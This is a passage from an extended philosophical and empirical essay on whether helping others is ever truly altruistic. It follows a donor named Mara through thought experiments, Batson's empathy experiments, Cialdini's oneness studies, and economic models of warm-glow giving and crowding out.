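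Feinberg's "paradox of hedonism" is more troublesome for her. He imagines a man called Jones who cares nothing for science, nature, art, sport or the misery of millions, and wants only to be happy. Jones will almost certainly be miserable, because people find happiness while pursuing other things. If treating everything else as a mere means to happiness prevents happiness, then happy people must want some other things for their own sake. This argument does bear on terminal desires, but its main premise is a generalisation about what makes people happy, which Feinberg supports with common observation rather than data. The argument also wouldn't show that happy people want the welfare of others for its own sake, since what they want may be something else, such as playing chess.

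### Imagined cases

When Mara helps people, she usually also believes that she has helped them and feels better for it. Philosophers have invented cases in which some of these happen without the others.

The philosopher Stephen Law, writing for the John Templeton Foundation, imagines a choice between giving $100 to save several lives and taking a pill that would make him falsely believe he had done so. With the pill, he would feel just as generous and still have the $100. He says he would give the money away. If he is right about what he would choose, he wants something besides the good feeling, like the mother who would not settle for a false belief that her son was well. He might want the lives to be saved, or he might want to actually be generous.

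Suppose Mara is offered a pill that would make her believe everyone in the world is well, without affecting what she believes about her own generosity. She might refuse it only because she dislikes being deceived, so a better test would offer her an alternative that is better for other people and worse for her. Suppose instead that she must choose between two futures, and will forget having chosen. In one, everyone is well but she spends her life believing they are suffering, and in the other, they suffer but she believes they are well. If she chooses the first, she isn't doing it for any comfort, pride or clear conscience that she expects to have later.

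The best-known case of this kind is in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), which describes a tank where a person can have any experiences she likes for the rest of her life, believing that they are real. Nozick thinks that most of us would refuse to plug in, and concludes that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. However, he stipulates that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to help them. The case therefore tests hedonism rather than altruism. Nozick suggests that people refuse because they want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality, all of which a thoroughly selfish person could also want.

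Mara would have to drop the stipulation to make Nozick's thought experiment a test of altruism. She imagines a machine that will give her the experience of ending one epidemic after another while real children go without vaccines she could have bought. If she would enter Nozick's machine but not this one, the most likely reason is concern for the children.

Some of the reluctance to plug in may just be attachment to the life one knows. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay.

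Sober and Wilson argue that a hedonist can still explain why people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. On this account, life in the machine would be delightful, but the thought of it is horrible, and people choose the option that is less painful to think about now. Nozick partly anticipated this reply when he asked what a few moments of distress before plugging in could matter next to a lifetime of bliss. That is a good answer to a hedonist who thinks that people add up their future pleasures, but not to one who thinks that people's feelings while deciding determine their choice.

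The hedonist can give the same reply about the choice between two futures, since Mara may pick the first because she can't bear to think about the second. Whatever she chooses in any imagined case, the hedonist can say that the alternative was more painful to think about, so no imagined choice can refute this kind of hedonism. It still matters to Mara whether it is true. If she cares about strangers only because thinking of their suffering hurts her, she would stop caring about them after surgery that removed that pain.

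### After one's own death

Mara can rule out many more benefits by imagining results that come only after she dies. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks his audience to suppose that they will each live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent. If he is right, most people care about something they will never experience.

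Scheffler considers the objection that what bothers them is their present distress at the prospect. He replies that they would have nothing to be distressed about if the event itself didn't matter to them. This is Butler's argument with distress in place of pleasure, and it has the same weakness, since a hedonist can say that some thoughts are simply unpleasant, as some noises are. But Scheffler's reply is more persuasive here than in Lincoln's case, where the distress could come from the squealing itself. A person contemplating a distant asteroid is reacting only to her beliefs about what will happen.

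Much of the horror concerns family and friends, who would die early. To set this aside, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Everyone alive can live out a full life, but nobody will come after them. He finds it plausible that people in such a world would sink into apathy and despair. He concludes that, in some respects, it matters more to us that strangers come into existence than that we ourselves survive, since everyone now alive will die and nobody treats that as a catastrophe.

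Even if Scheffler is right about the despair, it needn't be altruistic. Part of his explanation is that people need a human future for their own activities to seem worthwhile. A cancer researcher may lose heart if nobody will be around to benefit from a cure. In a newspaper essay quoted by Big Think, he says even an "egotistic tycoon" devoted to his own glory might find his ambitions pointless if humanity were about to disappear. People also like to think that others will remember them, or that the future will contain a group in which they would have felt at home. A person can want these things for herself, even though she can get them only after her death.

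Another problem with the infertile world is that Mara's dismay might reflect only a wish for the species to continue, as in the case where happier beings peacefully inherit the Earth. A better case for her to imagine is a fund that will start paying for vaccinations a century after her death, in a country she has no ties with, under a name that isn't hers. It won't continue any project of hers, and she will never learn whether it worked. If she would still pay into it, safety, gratitude and fame are poor explanations for her doing so.

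Scheffler admits that conjectures about how people would react to such cases are "of questionable reliability" and impossible to verify, and Mara's answers about her fund are also conjectures.

### How honest answers go wrong

People are often wrong about why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation offer whatever explanation seems plausible, much as an observer would, rather than looking inward and reporting what they find.

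In choice-blindness studies, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for something else and ask her to explain the choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with photographs of faces, and participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained what had attracted them to a face they had turned down. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

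The studies show that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence, because people produce such explanations for choices they never made. Mara may still know something about what she wants. The shoppers knew that they wanted good stockings, and most of the choices studied took seconds, while Mara has been giving for years.

Mistakes about oneself also tend to be flattering. Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a flower in an upcoming charity drive. Eighty-three per cent said they would, and they expected 56 per cent of their fellow students to buy one. In the event, 43 per cent did. Mara's £200 is the same kind of prediction, so she should expect the real figure to be lower. Greenberg has noticed people reinterpreting even their pleasures as altruism, by claiming that they make friends to improve the world. He suspects that they have several terminal values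 and are recasting them as the one or two that their social circle approves of.

Other people make themselves out to be more selfish than they are. In *The Norm of Self-Interest* (1999), Dale Miller argues that Americans expect one another to act from self-interest and explain their own actions that way. He cites the sociologist Robert Wuthnow's finding that volunteers often said they did the work because it gave them something to do or got them out of the house. Lincoln's remark on the coach may be another example, since he had just been arguing to a companion that everyone acts selfishly and would have found it awkward to admit that he pitied a pig.

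So an unflattering answer isn't necessarily the honest one. Mara should doubt her explanation if she gives one reason to her colleagues and another to her sister, if it is just what a stranger would guess about any donor, or if it fits badly with what she does. For example, if she says that recognition means nothing to her but gives only when there is a list of donors, she has probably misjudged herself.

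An egoist may go further and say that people who think themselves altruistic are always deceiving themselves. Feinberg grants that this argument, unlike the others he examines, involves no logical mistake. But showing that people often deceive themselves doesn't show that they always do, and he thinks the egoist lacks evidence for the stronger claim. The same standard applies to Mara. Her failure to find a selfish purpose behind her concern doesn't show that there is none, particularly if she has tested only the purposes that she and her friend thought of.

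Self-questioning is most useful for identifying which benefits might sustain her concern and working out what she would do if each were the real reason for it. It can also reveal a purpose that she recognises as soon as her friend names it. She can't learn from it how much she would actually give without the benefit, but she can test some of her answers by acting on them. For example, she could give for a year through an intermediary who tells nobody, including her, what became of the money.

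## Testing by removing the side benefits of helping

Mara can only guess how much she would give if giving did nothing for her. In a laboratory, psychologists can remove one of the benefits of helping and see whether people still help. Daniel Batson and his colleagues have run such experiments since about 1980, mostly with students and with one person in need at a time.

### How the tests work

Batson and Shaw explain the method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank one morning. Frank has money, so he can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. At lunchtime Suzie finds two tickets to the concert in her mail from her father, and she walks coolly past Frank and invites John.

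Suzie's behavior that morning wasn't enough for Frank to tell what she wanted, because she had reason to be nice to him whether she was interested in him or in the concert. The tickets let her go to the concert without him, so what she did next showed which she had wanted. Frank could learn this only because he had thought of the concert as a possible motive.

Batson applied this reasoning to empathic concern, which In-Mind's *Altruism* describes as feeling for another person rather than feeling as they do. People who feel more of it tend to help more. According to Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, this is because empathic concern gives them a terminal desire for the other person's welfare. An egoist can explain the same pattern by saying that these people want something for themselves, such as relief from an unpleasant feeling. To test this, a researcher lets some participants get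 the relief without helping. If relief was all they wanted, those who feel a lot of empathy should help no more than anyone else.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

In the best-known of these experiments, which Batson, Duncan and colleagues published in 1981, students watched a young woman called Elaine try to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. They believed they were seeing her live on closed-circuit television. In fact she was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording. After her second attempt, Elaine told the assistant that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. The assistant suggested that the student might like to take her place.

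The researchers varied two things. To raise or lower empathy, they gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. To vary how easily students could escape, they told some that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and others that they could go. These are the percentages who agreed to take the shocks:

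| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

Among students with low empathy, helping fell from 64% to 18% when leaving was easy. Among those with high empathy, it was 9 percentage points higher when leaving was easy. If both groups had wanted only to stop feeling upset, an easy exit should have reduced helping in both. The argument depends on the low-empathy students because the drop in their helping shows that the exit was tempting.

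Each group had only eleven students, so if one student had changed her mind, her group's percentage would have moved by nine points. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Batson's team found the same pattern in several more experiments, with two ways of varying how easy it was to escape and two kinds of need.

In a 1983 experiment, they told students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who reported considerable empathy helped less when they could easily leave. Batson had expected this, since a person can want Elaine's suffering to end for its own sake and want even more to avoid severe pain. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the test one-sided, because low helping doesn't count against altruism even though high helping despite an easy exit counts against egoism. For the same reason, if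 Mara stopped giving when it became very expensive, her friend would learn how strong her concern was, but not whether it was terminal.

### Leaving without forgetting

A student who leaves the room may go on thinking about Elaine, and Hoffman and Hornstein suggested in 1991 that people who feel a lot of empathy expect this to happen. Few people whose mother was in distress would expect to feel better just by leaving her house. If the students who felt for Elaine expected to stay upset after leaving, helping her was the only way they could expect to feel better, even when they were free to go. An egoist would then predict the same results as Batson.

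Stocks and colleagues (2009) varied how easy participants thought it would be to put the person in need out of their minds. Participants who felt more empathy still helped more when they expected this to be fairly easy. So wanting to avoid troubling memories of the person doesn't seem to explain why people help in such experiments.

The result is weaker evidence against the kind of hedonism that says people choose whichever option is less painful to think about at the time. A student may believe that she will have forgotten Elaine by tomorrow and still find it painful to say no today. To test this kind of hedonism, a researcher would have to change what people feel while deciding, whereas Stocks changed what they expected to feel later.

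### Janet and the sealed envelopes

People might also help because they fear looking callous. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues proposed in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation* (1981) that people who feel empathy help partly because others might judge them. An egoist can add that people expect harsher judgement for refusing someone they obviously feel sorry for.

Fultz and colleagues tested this in 1986. Women students read two notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state who was lonely and wanted a friend. The researchers asked half of them to read objectively, paying attention to how Janet got her message across, and the other half to imagine how she felt. The students then had an unexpected chance to spend time with Janet, and said how much they would offer over the next month.

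Some students believed their decision was secret. They read the notes from a sealed envelope, which they understood nobody else would open, and returned their answer in another. If they refused, Janet would never find out that anyone had asked them. The other students knew that the experimenter would read the notes and that Janet would hear of a refusal. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more help whether or not their decision was secret. In a companion study where all decisions were secret, students who reported more empathy also offered more help.

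In a preregistered study, *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the Janet experiment with 280 undergraduates. Neither secrecy nor the instruction to imagine Janet's feelings significantly changed how much students helped, but students who reported more empathy did help more. The published article calls this a partially successful replication, while a preprint, McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe (2022), says the results "sit uneasily" with the original evidence.

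The preprint seems closer to the truth on the main point. Fultz argued that raising people's empathy makes them help more even when nobody will know. If the empathy instructions don't increase helping in the first place, we can't test whether secrecy removes the increase. That leaves a correlation between reported empathy and volunteering, which could arise because generally kinder people both report more empathy and volunteer more. But the replication doesn't support the view that reputation explains the helping either, since students who expected others to find out did not help significantly more.

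McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a larger online study of 680 people, registered their plan in advance, and described their findings as "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping. However, egoists accept this link and disagree only about what explains it. Batson's explanation still depends heavily on small experiments from the 1980s.

### Guilt, pride and good news

People can feel guilty about not helping even when nobody else knows. Batson's group therefore gave people excuses for not helping, assuming that a person with a good excuse expects to feel less guilty. Batson and Shaw describe three such experiments from 1988, all with the results Batson predicted.

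In one experiment, students could fill out a form to pledge time to help a young woman. Some students' forms showed that five out of seven earlier students had agreed to help, while others' showed that only two had. Students with low empathy helped less when most of the earlier students had refused, but those with high empathy helped at a high rate either way.

Another experiment gave some people an excuse to be selfish. Participants could work on one task to win raffle tickets for themselves, or on another to spare someone electric shocks. The researchers told some of them that one task used numbers and the other used letters, and that most people preferred the kind used in the raffle task. A participant could then choose the raffle task and tell herself that she just liked numbers. Participants with high empathy did not use this excuse.

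One experiment measured how hard people tried to help. Volunteers could take another person's shocks only if they passed a qualifying test. Someone who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then fail, as long as the test seemed hard enough for failure to look natural. Participants with low empathy did worse when told that most people failed than when told that most people passed, while those with high empathy did better. The high-empathy result is harder to explain as guilt avoidance than simply agreeing to help would be, because trying harder made people more likely to get the shocks.

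These experiments depend on the excuses working, but perhaps a person who feels deeply for someone can't accept an excuse that would satisfy her if she felt little. An egoist could then explain why the excuses made a difference only to people with low empathy, much as he explained why only they were tempted to leave Elaine. This reply is more plausible for the pledge form than for the qualifying test, since even someone with a strict conscience might forgive herself for failing a test that most people fail.

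Pride requires a different test, because only the person who helps can take pride in having helped. Batson's group told participants they could save someone from shocks without giving anything up. Half then learned that, by chance, they wouldn't get the opportunity. In some cases the person was going to escape the shocks anyway. Participants with high empathy cheered up when they learned the person would escape, whether or not they had helped. If they had been looking forward to feeling proud, losing the opportunity should have disappointed them.

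The researchers also tried to find out what participants were thinking about while deciding whether to help. They asked them to name the ink colour of various words, which people do more slowly when a word relates to something on their mind. Among participants with high empathy, those who helped tended to be slower with words about the victim's situation, such as "loss" and "needy", but not with words about rewards or guilt. This is weak evidence about terminal desires, because people can be thinking about a task rather than their reason for doing it, as when a man who repairs cars only for money thinks about engines while he works.

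Mara's pleasure at hearing that an outbreak has ended suggests a motive that none of these experiments removes. She might help in order to enjoy the good news, in which case she wouldn't care who ended the outbreak. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed in 1989 that people who feel empathy help so that they can share the other person's joy. They told some participants that they would hear how the person got on, and others that they wouldn't. Empathy was associated with helping in both groups, which counts against the proposal. But the researchers had reason to think their attempt to vary empathy had failed. When they regrouped participants by how much more empathy than distress they reported, the link appeared only among those who expected to hear the outcome.

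*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) addressed the question in three experiments. In two of them, participants chose between hearing another interview with a person in need and hearing one with somebody else. Before choosing, they learned that the person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being much better by the next interview. Someone hoping to share in a happy ending should be keener to listen when the odds are better. Participants with high empathy chose to hear from the person more often than those with low empathy did, but showed no sign of becoming keener as the odds improved. They seem to have wanted to know how the person was, even if the news was likely to be bad. Because participants chose only which interview to hear, this is indirect evidence about why people help.

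### Helping as a cure for sadness

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy for someone who is suffering makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. This motive differs from wanting to get away from Elaine, because the sadness might last after the student leaves, and anything pleasant might relieve it.

The obvious test is to promise people something pleasant whether or not they help. People who help only to improve their mood should have less reason to do so if they expect to feel better soon anyway. Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988 and claimed some support for the mood explanation, but admitted that the evidence was weak. Batson's group ran two such experiments in 1989, one in which participants could take shocks for another student and one in which they could help a young woman supporting her younger brother and sister after their parents' deaths.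 Participants with high empathy helped more even when they expected to feel better anyway.

Batson and Shaw concluded that the sadness explanation was probably wrong, but added that "we may be the ones who are wrong". They were not neutral, since the experiments were Batson's own. But in 1997 Cialdini himself and his colleagues wrote that even champions of egoistic explanations had conceded that Batson had credible evidence of selflessness. Cialdini's team then proposed an entirely different explanation.

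### Seeing oneself in the other person

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued that when people feel close to someone or imagine that person's point of view, they begin to see part of themselves in the other. Cialdini called this feeling "oneness" and argued that if a helper's sense of self extends to the person she helps, her help may not be selfless.

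In Cialdini's first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative of their own sex. They then imagined this person had just been evicted and said how much help they would give, from none to a rent-free home. They also rated their empathic concern, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, Cialdini asked them to choose among seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how readily they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person.

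Oneness correlated with helping at 0.76, and empathic concern at 0.45. When Cialdini considered all the feelings together, oneness uniquely explained 30 per cent of the variation in helping, and empathic concern less than half of one per cent. Two further studies, with needs ranging from finding a telephone to caring for orphaned children, gave the same pattern. In Cialdini's view, empathic concern is mainly a sign of oneness and does little by itself to produce help.

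Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the helpers are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being similar to someone from being the same person. If Sophia, aged 30, saves money for when she is 70, she is looking after herself, however much she will have changed by then, whereas if she gives the money to a twin who shares all her tastes, she is looking after somebody else. Drawing two overlapping circles doesn't mean believing that two people are one. The philosopher Joshua May points out that anyone who really believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

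Cialdini says that people merge their idea of themselves with their idea of the other person but still know that they are two people, since nobody who stubs a toe expects a friend to feel the same pain. But a student who knows that her evicted brother is someone else can want him to have a home for his own sake, however much of herself she sees in him. Cialdini also argues that helping relatives can be a form of self-interest because they share our genes. That is a claim about biological fitness, and it doesn't show what motivates the student.

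It is also unclear what the circles and the word "we" measure. People say "we" about their families, and they have many reasons to take in a homeless brother, including duty and habit, so it is not surprising that closeness predicts such an offer better than a rating of momentary tenderness. The students also only said what they would do, without having to do it. Batson, Sager and colleagues (1997) identified several problems with Cialdini's methods and ran two experiments designed to avoid them. In those experiments, empathy again clearly contributed to helping.

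Mara's concern for strangers might still depend on oneness. She could care about them for their own sake, but only because she sees something of herself in them. That concern isn't selfish, but it might fade in an upload that saw little of itself in human beings.

### What elimination leaves standing

Batson defends his conclusion with Sherlock Holmes's line that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth. The argument works only if the list of alternative explanations is complete and each one has been ruled out, and neither condition holds here.

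Cialdini and colleagues point out that Batson's group mostly tested selfish motives one at a time, in different situations. For example, making a decision secret removes the fear of disapproval but not guilt, and excuses may relieve guilt but not sadness. People may have volunteered to see Janet out of guilt and taken Elaine's shocks to avoid thinking about her later, so each experiment could have excluded one selfish motive while another was at work. Mara guarded against this problem by keeping the earlier losses in place each time she imagined losing another benefit of giving. To explain Batson's results this way, though, the egoist has to suppose that a different selfish motive was at work in each experiment and produced the result Batson predicted every time. That is possible, but it becomes harder to believe as the experiments accumulate.

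The experiments didn't test for every selfish motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that participants may have helped to avoid divine punishment. Many people believe in a God who sees everything, and they would expect him to know they had refused even if their answer was in a sealed envelope. But this would explain the effect of empathy only if they also thought God was more likely to punish them for abandoning someone they pity. Researchers could test this by comparing believers with atheists. If atheists who feel empathy help just as much in secret, fear of God can't be the general explanation.

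Social norms are a bigger gap, because almost any norm might give someone a terminal desire to comply with it. The high-empathy students in the Elaine experiment had read that she shared their values. They may have been following a norm of standing by people like themselves, which they would break by leaving even if leaving was easy. The pledge-form experiment is some evidence against this. High-empathy students still helped after learning that five of seven students had refused, which should have weakened any impression that students were expected to help. But people can follow a norm even when most others around them ignore it.

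Principlism is also still possible. Batson wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence either way on whether people have upholding a moral principle as a terminal aim. This uncertainty matters more for Mara than for the students, since a principle is a more natural explanation for monthly payments to strangers than for a sudden offer to take someone's shocks.

Finally, some helping may have no terminal aim behind it. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, and sometimes because of evolved tendencies. Habit is unlikely to explain why students volunteer for electric shocks, since few can have done so before, but it is a much better explanation for Mara's monthly bank transfer.

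Batson's experiments make the most familiar forms of egoism less plausible. People who feel for someone in need don't seem to be helping only to escape the sight of suffering, avoid disapproval or cheer themselves up. Altruism explains their behavior well, but the evidence doesn't yet favor it over every serious alternative.

### From one sufferer to humanity

Batson may be right about Elaine and Janet, but each was one person with a name and a problem the participant could help with within a month. Batson accepts that abstract, impersonal and long-lasting needs are less likely to arouse empathic concern. Most of the people Mara wants to help have needs of this kind, and she will never read a note from any of them. She may feel empathy when she sees a photograph of one child, but that hardly explains why she cares about the other children.

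Her concern also isn't necessarily selfish just because it involves little empathy. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center, Batson agrees that much helping isn't altruistic, but he allows that altruism may have sources besides empathic concern. Experiments on empathy can't show whether concern for humanity is altruism from one of these other sources.

These experiments affect where the burden of proof lies. Most acts of helping could be selfish, altruistic or both. Batson and Shaw argue that as long as egoism could explain them all, it was reasonable to prefer it as the simpler theory. Once there is good evidence that some people sometimes help for another's sake, we no longer have this reason to assume that the unclear cases are selfish. Mara's friend therefore can't just say that everybody is selfish underneath, though the fact that some students helped Elaine doesn't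 show that Mara's own giving is altruistic.

She can still borrow the designs. To find out whether she gives to relieve her own distress, she could stop reading about outbreaks for a year, cancel the charity's letters and replace the automatic transfer with a plain monthly reminder to decide how much to send. If she gave as much as before, she probably wasn't giving to escape upsetting news. If she gave less, she might have stopped caring, or she might only have stopped thinking about the children. To find out whether she wants happy endings, she could ask the charity for two reports, one on a programme that almost certainly worked and one on a programme that may have failed, and notice which she wants to read first.

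## Testing whether people want the good done or want to do it

Batson's experiments changed what a helper could gain from helping, while economists have changed who else gives. If Mara wants only that the children get their vaccines, a stranger's pound is as good as hers, and she can happily give less when others contribute. But if she wants to be someone who gives, the stranger's pound doesn't satisfy that desire.

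Economists call this second motive *warm glow*, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, apart from the good the gift does. *Crowding out* is when people give less because others are giving more. The amount of crowding out should depend on how strong each motive is.

### A model of giving

*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) models both motives mathematically. A person divides her income between her own consumption and a gift to a charity, which also receives gifts from other people. As EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* explains, a "pure altruist" in this model cares about her consumption and the total the charity receives, a pure warm-glow giver cares about her consumption and the size of her own gift, and an "impure altruist" cares about all three.

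Suppose Mara has an income of 100 and puts one fifth of the weight on the charity. If she is a pure altruist, her utility is

U = 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln G.

The logarithms mean that an extra pound matters less to her the more there is already. She does best when the last pound she gives adds as much utility as the last pound she keeps:

0.2 / (g + H) = 0.8 / (w − g), so g = 0.2w − 0.8H.

If she is a warm-glow giver, g takes the place of G in her utility, and H drops out:

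0.2 / g = 0.8 / (w − g), so g = 0.2w.

The table shows what she gives if nobody else contributes, if others give 10, and if the government taxes her 10 and gives it to the charity, leaving her an income of 90. In the middle row, she splits the fifth equally between G and g.

| | Nobody else gives | Others give 10 | A tax on her funds the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Half of each | 20 | 16.9 | 15 |
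| Pure warm-glow giver | 20 | 20 | 18 |

When others give 10, the pure altruist gives 12, rather than the 10 she gives under the tax, because their gift makes her better off. Her money and their gift total 110, and she wants a fifth of that, 22, to go to the charity. The others have already given 10, so she gives 12. Under the tax, the total is only 100, so she wants the charity to have 20. It already has 10, so she gives the other 10. The warm-glow giver gives less under the tax only because she is poorer.

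The tax is the better test because a pure altruist may not give less when others give more. Her gift of 12 in the second column depends on her valuing the charity's first pounds more than its later ones. But Mara may care about each child equally and know that there will always be more children to vaccinate. Her utility might then be 80 ln x + G, and she would keep 80 for herself whatever others do. She would give 20 whether others give nothing or 10, just like the warm-glow giver. Only the tax would distinguish them, because she would cut her gift to 10. Any pure altruist who still gives something after such a tax will have cut her gift by the full amount of the tax, since it leaves her with the same choices between her own consumption and the charity's total.

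### Gifts that add nothing

Pure altruists who value a charity's output logarithmically would stop giving once others gave enough. In the example, Mara gives nothing once others give 25. Andreoni argued that if donors were pure altruists, the share of people who contribute would shrink towards zero in a large economy. That prediction doesn't fit charities like the American Red Cross. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, note that most American households give each year and that giving averages nearly 2 per cent of income. They infer that people have motives besides the charity's output. The inference is weaker for causes where the need is practically endless, because someone who values each extra pound equally has no reason to stop when others give.

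Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, looked for warm glow by ensuring that gifts didn't change how much a charity received. Students at a Minnesota university each chose one of ten charities to receive $10 from the experimenter. Each student then got $10 and could give any part of it to the charity, but the experimenter would reduce his own donation by the same amount. In the last of the six sessions, both sums were $15. Because the charity's total was fixed and the choices were anonymous, a pure altruist had no reason to give anything.

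Of the 102 students who showed they understood the rules, 57 per cent gave something. The average gift was about a fifth of the money. Crumpler and Grossman compare this with experiments in which gifts did reach a charity and people gave 30 to 50 per cent. They conclude that warm glow accounts for a substantial part of giving.

That comparison is rough, because the other experiments used different people and procedures. A student who gave $4 also saved the experimenter $4, and may have given for that reason or because they thought the experimenter hoped for a gift. Confusion could also produce gifts, since a student who misunderstood could err only by giving too much. In the first two sessions, 77 per cent of the students who later answered correctly gave something. In the other four, where students had to work out what the charity would receive before they chose, 51 per cent still did. Some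 of the earlier givers may not have realised when they chose that their money would make no difference.

### Books for children after a fire

A more informative experiment used the tax comparison. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged between 1 and 12, whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The Red Cross would give the child books. A foundation paid a fixed sum towards them, the student could add to it, and nobody else would contribute. This made G an amount that the student knew and could change, whereas a gift to a large charity barely changes a budget of millions.

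Each student decided how much to give under six combinations of foundation money and money of their own, and the researchers carried out one decision at random. In one combination the foundation paid $4 and the student had $46. In another the foundation paid $10 and the student had $40, as if a tax had moved $6 from the student to the child. A pure altruist would give $6 less in the second case, which would be complete crowding out. After adjusting for students who gave everything or nothing, average crowding out was 97 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete. When the foundation's payment rose from $28 to $34 and the student again had $6 less, crowding out was only 82 per cent.

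If the researchers had tested only the smaller sums, they would have concluded that the students were pure altruists. Someone with mixed motives behaves more like a warm-glow giver as more of the need is met, because another dollar does less for the child but her own gift means as much to her as before. In the table, a tax of 10 cuts the "half of each" giver's gift by 5 if others give nothing, but by only about 1.7 if they already give 50. A single measurement of crowding out is therefore weak evidence about the mixture of motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that crowding out of 80 per cent could come from someone who cares mostly about the child or from someone who cares only about giving.

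They fitted a formula like the one above to all six decisions and estimated that the average student put a weight of 0.594 on the child's total and 0.021 on the gift itself. They classified 37 students as pure altruists, 33 as having both motives and 8 as pure warm-glow givers, and could not classify the other seven. These labels are approximate, since each depends on six choices and an assumed formula. The fall in crowding out is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce a fall at least as large about 7% of the time.

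We can use the average weights to predict the result of Crumpler and Grossman's experiment. Because the charity's total was fixed, only the weights on the student's own money (0.385) and on the gift (0.021) would affect the choice, so the average student would give 0.021/0.406 of the money, or about 5 per cent. The students actually gave four times as much. A few people with a strong taste for giving could explain some of the gap, and kindness to the experimenter could explain some of the rest. The books experiment is more trustworthy on the relative size of the two motives, because it compared choices by the same person and the gifts did some good. But warm glow may not be as weak in other settings. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, for instance, expect their estimates to be a poor guide to gifts to a person's old university.

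### Glow or duty

These experiments show only that a person's own gift matters to her apart from its effect on the total. The "warm glow" model doesn't require that the gift matter because giving feels good, although the name suggests this. Andreoni lists guilt and social pressure among the reasons for giving, and EconPort describes the glow as something like the feeling of "having done their thing".

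Mara gives a tenth of her salary. If she earns 100, she gives 10 whether or not others contribute, and if a tax takes 10 from her, she gives 9. A warm-glow giver with a weight of one tenth would behave in exactly the same way. But Mara may get no pleasure from giving. She may simply think that everybody who can afford it ought to give a tenth, in which case her motive is principlism. Similarly, someone who has promised to visit a friend in hospital can't keep the promise by sending a cousin, however much the friend likes the cousin, but it would be odd to infer that she visits for the pleasure of doing it herself.

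A framing experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, described by Crumpler and Grossman, is open to the same two interpretations. Students began with $18 while a charity had $2, or with $15 while the charity had $5. When students weren't told where the charity's money came from, the extra $3 did not crowd out their gifts at all. When they were told that everyone had started with $20 and paid a tax to the charity, crowding out was complete. The sums were identical, so a pure altruist should have responded the same way both times. Eckel and her colleagues think that people get a warm glow from a tax they know they have paid. But a student who has paid $5 in tax may also feel that she has done her share. Either way, complete crowding out doesn't prove pure altruism, since these students were apparently counting their own contributions.

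Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, point out that researchers have to infer a person's goal from context as well as behavior. To tell whether Mara gives out of duty or for the warm glow, her friend would have to vary something other than how much other people give. If Mara became convinced that her taxes already covered her fair share, she might stop giving if her motive was duty, but she would not stop if she gave because she enjoyed it.

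### Paying to avoid being asked

A person may also care about giving the gift herself because someone expects it from her. Andreoni and Payne observe that people rarely give unless asked, and that saying no feels bad. If people give to avoid that feeling, they should be willing to sacrifice something to avoid being asked.

Dana, Cain and Dawes tested this in *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006). They used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. After deciding how to divide $10, participants learned that they could take $9 and leave instead. If they left, the other person would get nothing and would never hear about the game. About a third took the $9.

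Paying to leave the game is a strange choice for a selfish person, who could have stayed and kept all $10. It is also strange for someone who wants the other person to have money, since she could have stayed, kept $9 and given away $1. It makes sense for someone who doesn't want to disappoint the other person or look bad to them. Almost nobody paid to leave in another version, where the recipient would never learn about the game even if the participant stayed, and any gift would arrive as part of a payment for something else.

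People sometimes avoid appeals for a more creditable reason, because they know they will feel for the person in need and want to help. But the recipient was no better off in the private version, so participants with that reason should have left both games.

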